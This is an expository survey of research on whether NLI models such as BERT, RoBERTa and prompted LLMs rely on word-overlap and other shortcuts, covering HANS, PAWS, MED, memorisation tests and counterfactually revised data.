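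Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) give two possible explanations for BERT's failures in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. BERT may already represent the relevant grammar but not have learned to use it for inference. In that case, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others. If BERT instead lacks the grammatical information, it should need many examples and improve only on the construction they contain.

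One experiment used hypotheses from MultiNLI as premises and paired each with a non-entailed hypothesis made by exchanging its subject and object. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." The experiment added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data. Even the largest set was about 0.3% of MultiNLI, and accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

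Adding 405 examples raised BERT's accuracy on HANS subject-object swaps from 19% to 100%. (The 19% is an average over 100 training runs, whereas McCoy and colleagues' 0% came from one run.) Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the added data. With 1,215 examples, it rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels brought no improvement, so the grammar of the examples mattered.

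Accuracy on non-entailed pairs can also rise because a model predicts "non-entailment" more often. Averaging the accuracies on the two labels corrects for this. The table shows BERT's accuracy without the added pairs and with 1,215 of them.

| HANS group | Entailed | Not entailed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96% → 77% | 28% → 73% | 62% → 75% |
| Subsequence | 99% → 85% | 5% → 23% | 52% → 54% |
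| Constituent | 99% → 97% | 13% → 18% | 56% → 58% |

BERT became better at telling entailed from non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap group. In the subsequence group, a loss on one label offset most of the gain on the other. On passives, accuracy rose from 1% to 13% for non-entailed pairs but fell from 100% to 67% for entailed pairs, a net loss. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already encoded the grammatical information it needed for many constructions, but perhaps not for passives.

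A model can also recover quickly after retraining by learning to ignore one particular phrase. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned ESIM on just 100 examples with "and true is true" and closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the altered and original pairs. They took this as a sign of a gap in the training data rather than a weakness of the model. But a simple network that Naik and colleagues had retrained on pairs containing "and false is not true" scored 69% on new pairs with the same phrase, almost as high as on unaltered pairs, and only 49% when the phrase was "green is not red".

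Rozen and colleagues found a similar limit with their sentences about lending and giving. Fine-tuning on up to 4,000 examples raised BERT's accuracy on contradictions to about 90%, even though the training and test sentences came from different templates. But a model trained only on simple sentences did worse on complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences, so success on one set of examples does not establish that a model has learned the general rule.

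Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. MultiNLI arguably does not meet that standard for HANS, because it contains so few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. If so, a low HANS score is weak evidence against a model's architecture, though the model's answers are still wrong. Better training data may not be enough to fix this, since standard neural models also failed to generalise on artificial inference datasets that Geiger and colleagues built to be provably fair in this sense. Only models designed for the task, which combined the premise and hypothesis step by step, did well, and even they made mistakes.

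A later experiment by Rajaee and colleagues also points to the inference data as the source of BERT's bias. They first had BERT, without fine-tuning, fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between premise and hypothesis. It scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After fine-tuning on samples of 32 MultiNLI examples, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. Before fine-tuning, though, BERT labelled only 42% of MultiNLI correctly, so it had little inference ability for the fine-tuning to bias.

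### Does the bias grow with overlap?

Every HANS pair has full overlap, so HANS can't show how models behave when overlap is lower. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, with the pairs sorted by containment.

| Containment | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full overlap) | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
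| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| 0 (no shared words) | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only at full overlap. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 13.3% at full overlap and 83.0% just below it. This suggests that the models' rule was closer to "a hypothesis with no new words is entailed" than to "the more overlap, the more likely entailment". This rule fits how crowd workers wrote, since they nearly always used at least one new word when writing a neutral or false sentence.

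The 13.3% may be too low because of labelling errors, which Rajaee and colleagues say are a particular problem in SNLI's rare groups. If workers had mislabelled 2% of the roughly 16,000 full-overlap entailments in SNLI's training set, that would account for about 320 of the roughly 700 exceptions, and BERT would be marked wrong for each one it labelled correctly. But even if BERT were wrongly marked down on half of the pairs, it would still have failed on most of the rest. Labelling errors also can't explain the results on HANS, because its templates fix the labels.

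The sharp change just below full overlap may also depend on who wrote the pairs. In Naik and colleagues' antonym test, each hypothesis usually has one new word, yet the models mostly answered "entailment". Those models were older and lacked BERT's pretraining. The test pairs also differed, because a program chose each new word from a dictionary of antonyms. A crowd worker is more likely to choose a familiar contrast that appears often in the training data, such as "sleeping" for "running".

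At low overlap, the models tend to predict non-entailment. When fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, BERT labels 96.7% of non-entailed pairs correctly but only 55.5% of entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, and it covers a much wider range of overlap than the bias towards entailment. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" clearly entails "People are outside", but the two sentences share no words, so a model that relies on matching words has no evidence to use.

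Some of this gap may reflect difficulty rather than bias, because entailments with few shared words require background knowledge, such as that a couple are people or that grass is normally outdoors. BERT also does slightly better on entailments with no shared words than on those with a few, which a simple overlap rule would not predict. Naik and colleagues' added phrase is better evidence about bias, despite its other problems, because it lowers overlap without changing the knowledge required.

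*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also compared different versions of the same pair. The researchers had one language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept those with a reliable statistical link to a label. A second language model rewrote pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a third checked the result. If removing the pattern lowered a classifier's probability for the linked label, they counted the classifier as depending on that pattern. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six, and they found the known overlap and negation biases again. RoBERTa did not depend on the patterns linked to contradiction, although it was trained on the same data as BERT.

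## Do larger models and current language models still rely on overlap?

Most of the failures on HANS come from models of about BERT's size, fine-tuned for only a few epochs (passes through the training data). Bandel and colleagues varied both size and training time. They fine-tuned the "base" and "large" versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, and tested them after one epoch and after six on the lexical overlap part of HANS. To measure reliance on the heuristic, they calculated

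accuracy on pairs the heuristic gets right − accuracy on pairs it gets wrong.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100, and one that favours neither label scores about 0. The figures below are medians of six training runs, except for the last column, which averages the two HANS accuracies.

| Model | Epochs | MultiNLI | HANS overlap, entailed | HANS overlap, not entailed | Heuristic score | Average |
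|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50.5% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | 59.4% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | 90.6% |
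| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 | 96.0% |

The score, which is the difference between two accuracies, fell from 93.7 for BERT-base after one epoch to 4.2 for RoBERTa-large after six. The 4.2 is probably a misprint for 7.2, because the accuracies in that row differ by 7.2 and the score matches the difference exactly in every other row. Either value is small enough to show that RoBERTa-large no longer predicted entailment whenever the overlap was full.

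A model with a low score can still perform poorly. BERT-base's score dropped by 75 points between the first epoch and the sixth, but its average accuracy rose by only about two. Its accuracy rose by 40 points on non-entailed pairs and fell by 35 on entailed ones, so it had stopped favouring "entailment" without learning to distinguish the two kinds of pair. The other three models learned to distinguish them or got better at it.

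Increasing model size may not keep improving results on HANS. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3, a far larger model than RoBERTa, did about as well there as RoBERTa when both were trained on MultiNLI.

Success on HANS also did not carry over to PAWS, a harder test of the same kind. PAWS contains pairs of questions with nearly the same words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and a model has to decide whether they mean the same. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, another pretrained model, on ordinary question pairs. It scored 92.5% on more pairs of that kind but only 42.0% on the PAWS pairs with different meanings. Tu and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, suggest that PAWS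 is harder because its sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS and grammatically more complex. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

### Why the ordinary test set missed the change

BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI rose by 0.7 points while its heuristic score fell by 75. The ordinary test could not show the drop because it contains almost no pairs on which the heuristic fails.

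Counts of non-entailed pairs with full overlap in MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs range from 261 to 727. At those rates, the matched development set of 9,815 pairs would contain between 7 and 18 such pairs. Getting all of them wrong instead of right would lower a model's accuracy by 0.07 to 0.19 points, while two training runs of the same model can differ by more than a point.

Most of the 5.5-point difference on MultiNLI between the first and last rows of the table must therefore come from other improvements. Someone choosing between two versions of a model by MultiNLI accuracy would have little reason to prefer the one that no longer relied on the heuristic.

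### Identical training, different results

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MultiNLI development set, but between 5% and 55% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs.

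| Non-entailed HANS pairs, 100 runs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

For sentences that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. An experimenter who trained only one model could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes it into account. On passives, no run scored above 4%, so variation between runs does not explain that failure.

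The runs also made some of the same mistakes on MultiNLI itself. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis is "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle", which swaps the two animals. None of the 100 models labeled it a contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found support for this. If every possible setting of the model is a point on a landscape whose height is the training error, the runs that did well on the overlap pairs lie in one valley and those that did badly lie in another.

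This variation makes it harder to judge the effect of longer training. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. But when Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of three, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, and RoBERTa's stayed at 48.2%. BERT's gain was about as large as the differences between their runs.

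The results may disagree partly because the comparisons start from different numbers of epochs. Bandel and colleagues compared six epochs with one, and much of their improvement may have come in the second and third. They also tested only the overlap part of HANS, where BERT's results vary most. Training for several epochs rather than one seems to help, but the evidence for training far beyond three is mixed.

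Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 study tested BERT, a model from 2018, so its results don't show how current models behave. With ordinary training, BERT's average accuracies on the three non-entailed parts of HANS were about 10%, 1% and 5%, within or close to the range that McCoy and colleagues had found.

### Where the bias comes from

Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models do better on HANS because they learn from the few training pairs that break the heuristic. They sorted MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs by containment and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest-containment pairs. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and most of the pretrained models ended up near 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

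Accuracy got close to chance when the removed pairs reached 6.4%. This is probably a share of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs. That is far more than the 727 with full overlap, so the models must also have learned from pairs in which most, but not all, of the hypothesis came from the premise.

Rajaee and colleagues appear to contradict this. They trained models on all of MultiNLI and then continued training on about 66,000 difficult pairs, which raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 55.9%. Accuracy still reached 50.3% when they left the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap out of the second stage, and 51.1% when they left out all 6,350 non-entailed pairs with a containment of at least 0.8. They concluded that such pairs are not the main reason the second stage works.

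However, their models had already trained on all of those pairs in the first stage, whereas Tu and colleagues' models never trained on the removed pairs. The two results are compatible, because a model may need examples that contradict the heuristic at some point in training, after which other difficult pairs may be enough to weaken the heuristic further.

Rajaee and colleagues also tried other sample sizes in their few-example experiment, which suggested that the bias comes from the inference data. BERT came to prefer "entailment" almost at once.

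| MultiNLI examples | Accuracy on MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

Full overlap is so rare in MultiNLI that a random sample of 32 pairs would often contain none. BERT can't have learned the rule from examples of it. It more likely learned that entailed hypotheses tend to resemble their premises, and extended this looser tendency to full overlap. When Rajaee and colleagues drew the examples evenly from four levels of overlap, the bias was usually weaker, but the results varied widely from run to run.

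Even if the heuristic comes from the inference data, pretraining may affect how easily a model learns the exceptions to it. Bandel and colleagues compared base and large models before fine-tuning, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The large models' perplexity was 4% to 8% lower on ordinary sentences and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. They suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare cases in general, including the rare pairs that break the heuristic. This is a plausible guess, but two families of models are too few to demonstrate it.

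### Models that answer from a prompt

Most people now use language models by giving them instructions, without fine-tuning them on a dataset such as MultiNLI. A model used this way might not have the overlap heuristic, or it might have learned it from its training text.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, the 530-billion-parameter model Megatron-Turing NLG scored 70.2% on HANS with two solved examples in the prompt. Using only entailed pairs as examples raised this to 73%, and using more examples and changing the cut-off between the two answers raised it to 78.6%. Some of the model's errors therefore came from a general preference for one answer, which changing the cut-off can correct, rather than from an inability to tell the pairs apart.

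In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS and on 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The prompts contained no examples, except those used for the last row of the table.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
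|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 69.5 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
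| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 57.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 averaged about 90% over the six groups, compared with 76% for the crowd workers who took HANS in 2019 and 97% for the three linguists. It made no mistakes on non-entailed overlap pairs, where BERT had done badly, and most of its errors were on hypotheses that copy an unbroken stretch of the premise. Gemini-Pro was much weaker on these. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", it answered that the professor had recommended them and explained that the two sentences were "syntactically identical".

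Llama 2 13B behaved much like the fine-tuned models of 2019 on subsequences and constituents. Mistral-7B tended instead to predict non-entailment, even for about half of the entailed pairs, so its high accuracy on non-entailed pairs is not evidence of better comprehension.

The last row resembles the experiment with BERT and a handful of examples. After three ordinary MultiNLI examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 58%, well above the one third that a single repeated answer would give, so it was not simply answering everything the same way. The smaller ChatGLM3-6B also labelled every HANS pair as entailed after three examples, but it scored only 35.6% on MultiNLI, so its answers probably had little to do with overlap. GPT-4 was hardly affected, and improved on the constituent pairs.

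Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they answer directly. On HANS, the results for the three sizes of Llama 2 fit this conclusion only when the prompt includes examples. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs is then 75.3% for the smallest model, 48.5% for the middle one and 3.6% for the largest. Without examples, there is no such trend.

They also report that asking models to reason step by step makes them rely less on shortcuts. On HANS the benefit is uneven. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on non-entailed subsequences from 6.0% to 56.8% but lowered its accuracy on entailed ones from 99.7% to 52.5%, so the average barely changed. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on non-entailed constituents but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequences.

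All eight of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Searches of the research literature found no HANS scores for prompted models released in 2025 or 2026, although some may exist. It is therefore unclear whether today's strongest models ever mistake a near-copy for an entailment, and this can't be inferred from the failures of Llama 2 or Gemini-Pro.

### Shortcuts, or pairs seen in training?

MultiNLI and HANS have been on the web for years, so a prompted model's pretraining data may include the test pairs and their labels. A high score could then reflect memorization instead of inference or a shortcut, a problem that barely existed for BERT.

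Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, try to separate memory from shortcuts. They damage the sentences, for example by removing every noun or shuffling the words, and measure how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

share retained = 100 × (accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy before damage − chance).

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 88.9% on intact MultiNLI pairs and about 68.5% on pairs without nouns. Its advantage over the one-third chance level fell from 55.6 points to 35.2, so it kept 63% of that advantage. Where possible, the researchers first corrected for a model's general preference for one answer. This correction matters because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns.

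The study covers eight language models:

- open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B;
- models accessed through a provider: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7.

It includes no Claude or Gemini model and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o. Grok 4.7 is the only one that reasoned before answering.

Without nouns, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7 kept similar shares on the two datasets, 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 pairs from each.

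Memorization does not seem to explain the difference. The OLMo models' training text is public, and an earlier version contains passages from 21% of MultiNLI's premises but more than 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds. Across 80 comparisons, the four open models were not reliably better at handling damaged pairs when the premises were in that text.

Word overlap complicated one of the checks for memorisation, because a model can sometimes copy a hidden word instead of recalling it. The researchers hid a word in each MultiNLI pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it, which it did 56% of the time. When they hid only words that did not occur elsewhere in the pair, the rate dropped to 29%, about the same as for ANLI. When the hidden word did occur elsewhere in the pair, it was usually in the other sentence, where the model could copy it.

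The most direct evidence comes from 368 new pairs that none of the eight models could have seen, because their premises come from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For some, they followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and for others, they were told to avoid known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those that every volunteer gave the intended label.

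If models had relied on memory, they should have lost their resistance to damage on both kinds of new pair. In each column of the table, the first number is for the 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and the second is for the 148 pairs without the clues.

| Model | Accuracy, intact pairs (%) | Retained without nouns (%) | Retained with only nouns and verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
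| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

Every model did better on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the other set when nouns were removed. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never". One would expect this pattern if the models were using clues in the hypothesis, and it is good evidence against memory as the main explanation. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most pairs had only one human label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not rule out that the models accessed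 through a provider had also memorised parts of MultiNLI itself.

A model that can use a clue when half the sentence is missing may not depend on it when the sentence is whole. All eight models were right at least 93% of the time on intact pairs without the known clues.

None of these tests isolates word overlap, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether it contributes. It could explain part of their shuffling results, because shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change containment or Jaccard overlap. On MultiNLI, the six models with corrected scores kept 32% to 52% of their advantage after shuffling, but only 17% to 39% when given the hypothesis alone. For each model, the shuffled premise added 13 to 20 percentage points. Some of that may come from matching words, and some from words whose meanings fit or clash in any order, such as "sleeping" in one sentence and "running"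 in the other.

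## Can a one-word change make a good test of inference?

A one-word change can be a writer's shortcut or a hard test for a model, depending on whether the kind of edit predicts the label. In SNLI, full word overlap nearly always means entailment, so a model can label such a pair correctly without working out what the sentences mean. In DPR, where each hypothesis replaces a pronoun in the premise, near-copies are entailed only half the time, so noticing the edit doesn't help a model predict the label.

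An edit provides no information about the label if p(label | edit) = p(label) for every label. To get close to that, a test needs edits that preserve truth in some sentences but not in others, and ordinary grammar supplies many of them.

### Why the same edit can be safe or unsafe

"Some dogs ran" entails "Some animals ran", because every dog is an animal. "No dogs ran" does not entail "No animals ran", because a cat may have run. Both pairs replace "dogs" with "animals", and they differ only in whether the sentences begin with "some" or "no".

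This property of sentences is called monotonicity. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) defines a position in a sentence as upward monotone if replacing a term there with a more general one typically preserves entailment, and as downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one typically does.

| Premise | Does it still hold with "animals" for "dogs"? | With "puppies" for "dogs"? |
|---|---|---|
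| Some dogs ran | yes | no |
| No dogs ran | no | yes |
| All dogs ran | no | yes |
| Not all dogs ran | yes | no |
| Exactly two dogs ran | no | no |

In the fourth row, "all" reverses the direction and "not" reverses it back. One sentence can also contain both directions. "All dogs chased a red ball" entails "All puppies chased a red ball" and also "All dogs chased a ball".

Deletion follows the same rule, because removing a modifier usually makes a phrase more general. "Some small dogs ran" entails "Some dogs ran", but "No small dogs ran" does not entail "No dogs ran". Deletion in an "if" clause works as it does after "no". "If a large dog barks, the baby wakes" does not entail "If a dog barks, the baby wakes", since a small dog's bark may be too quiet to wake the baby.

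Verbs such as "believe" cause a different problem. "Ann believes that the dog ran" does not entail "The dog ran", although "Ann knows that the dog ran" does. The entailment depends on whether the verb implies that the clause after it is true, which is separate from monotonicity.

A program can work out some labels from such rules. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling*, illustrate an existing method with the premise "All animals outside are eating" and the hypothesis "All cats outside are playing":

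1. The program lines up the words that differ. "Animals" is more general than "cats", while "eating" and "playing" exclude each other.
2. It adjusts each relation for its context. After "all", going from "animals" to "cats" preserves truth, and the two activities still exclude each other.
3. It combines the results. An entailment followed by an exclusion gives an exclusion, so the label is contradiction.

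Replacing "all" with "some" would change the result of step 2. Some animals can be eating while others are playing, so neither statement would rule out the other, and the label would be neutral.

### Do models notice the direction?

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* Crowd workers saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and made that phrase more specific. "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll", but "There is a cat on the chair" does not entail "There is a cat sleeping on the chair". The workers' task was the same in both cases, so the label depends on the rest of the sentence.

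A program worked out the labels from the grammar, and three other workers judged each pair. Yanaka and colleagues kept only the 22% of pairs where all three agreed with the program. They then added pairs by swapping premises with hypotheses and by collecting examples from linguistics publications, for a total of 5,382.

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, labelled 82.7% of the upward pairs correctly but only 22.8% of the downward ones. Always giving the more common label would have scored 66% and 63%. The detailed results suggest that BERT treated removing words as safe and adding words as unsafe, whatever the context:

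- On downward pairs that required no knowledge of word meanings, such as those with an added modifier, it scored 18.8%. On those that did require it, it scored 46.1%.
- "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", although the hypothesis is longer. BERT scored 4.2% on upward pairs with "or".
- "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails the shorter "Not many campers have caught a cold". BERT scored 80.4% on downward pairs with "or".

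The training data contained few examples from which BERT could learn anything else. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set. When they added about 36,000 automatically generated pairs, most of them downward, accuracy rose to 70.3% on downward pairs and fell to 76.0% on upward ones. However, accuracy on the downward pairs with "or" fell from 80.4% to 40.6%, and accuracy on pairs where two reversals cancel out fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. BERT had apparently learned in part to predict the opposite direction, without fully learning which words reverse it.

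MED is also imbalanced. About 61% of its pairs are downward, so a program that assumed every position was downward would beat the 44.7% that BERT scored overall before the extra training.

### Replacing one word in a familiar sentence

One-word edits make up only 1% to 2% of SNLI and MultiNLI. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test set entirely from them. They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word, or occasionally a short phrase such as "electric guitar". A synonym or a more general word should give an entailment, and an opposite or a mutually exclusive term, such as "guitar" for "saxophone", should give a contradiction. Every new word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so no model could fail just because a word was unfamiliar.

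Three workers checked each pair by answering yes or no to three questions:

- Do the sentences describe the same event? If not, the label is contradiction.
- If they do, does the new sentence add information? If so, the label is neutral, and otherwise it is entailment.
- Is the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical? One "yes" was enough to discard the pair.

Each pair received the label that most annotators chose. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1% on the new pairs, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. The new pairs were therefore easier for people, but every model tested scored lower on them than on SNLI.

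| Model | Training data | SNLI test | One-word test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% | 19.1 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% | 16.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| ESIM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
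| KIM | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |

KIM is a version of ESIM that also uses WordNet, a database of relations between words. Its small drop suggests that the other models mainly lacked information about which words exclude each other.

ESIM seems to have learned such facts one word pair at a time. It scored 98.5% when at least 100 training contradictions had one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis, 70.6% when one to four did, and 40.2% when none did. It did well on colours (96.1%) and badly on planets (3.3%), which SNLI rarely mentions. This supports the idea that models do better on the familiar contrasts that crowd workers write than on the unusual ones that a program generates.

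Its 99.7% on synonyms doesn't show that it knows the words are synonyms, because a model that labels any near-copy an entailment would also get these pairs right. Glockner and colleagues attribute the models' high scores on these pairs to word overlap.

The test's labels are also unbalanced. Contradictions make up 7,164 of its 8,193 pairs, so always answering "contradiction" scores 87%, more than any model in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues advise against training on it or using it as a main test. A low score is still informative about a model trained on SNLI, where high overlap is associated with entailment, but a high score from a model trained on similar edits would mean little.

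The reversed passives in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* had the same weakness, but the swapped names did not, since a hypothesis-only classifier got only 16% of those pairs right.

### Edits that have to change the label

One way to keep a sentence from predicting its label is to reuse it with a different label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to revise SNLI pairs to fit a different label without making unnecessary changes. For each pair, workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. Other workers checked the results.

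Some of the revisions are edits a hurried writer would make. Cutting "while camping" from the hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" changed the label from neutral to entailment. In another pair, whose hypothesis is "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", changing "woman" to "person" in the premise changed the label from entailment to neutral.

Kaushik and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on different mixtures of the data.

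| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

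Training on 300 times as many original pairs raised accuracy on original test pairs from 72.2% to 90.4%, but accuracy on revised premises reached only 54.3%. Training on a mixture of 8,300 pairs scored ten points higher on revised premises. But the full SNLI training set gave the best result on revised hypotheses.

Revised premises are hard partly because they turn hypothesis clues against the model. Suppose a hypothesis-only classifier has accuracy a on the original pairs. If it is right about an original pair, it gives the same answer for both revised premises and is wrong twice. If it is wrong about the original, it is right for exactly one of the two. Its accuracy on revised premises must therefore be

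(1 − a) / 2.

The classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on all of SNLI's hypotheses scored 69.0% on original pairs. Its expected score on revised premises was therefore 15.5%, and its actual score was 15.4%. It scored 53.2% on revised hypotheses, well above chance, so workers who rewrote a hypothesis must have put many of the usual clues back in. For instance, "no" was among the words they most often inserted to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

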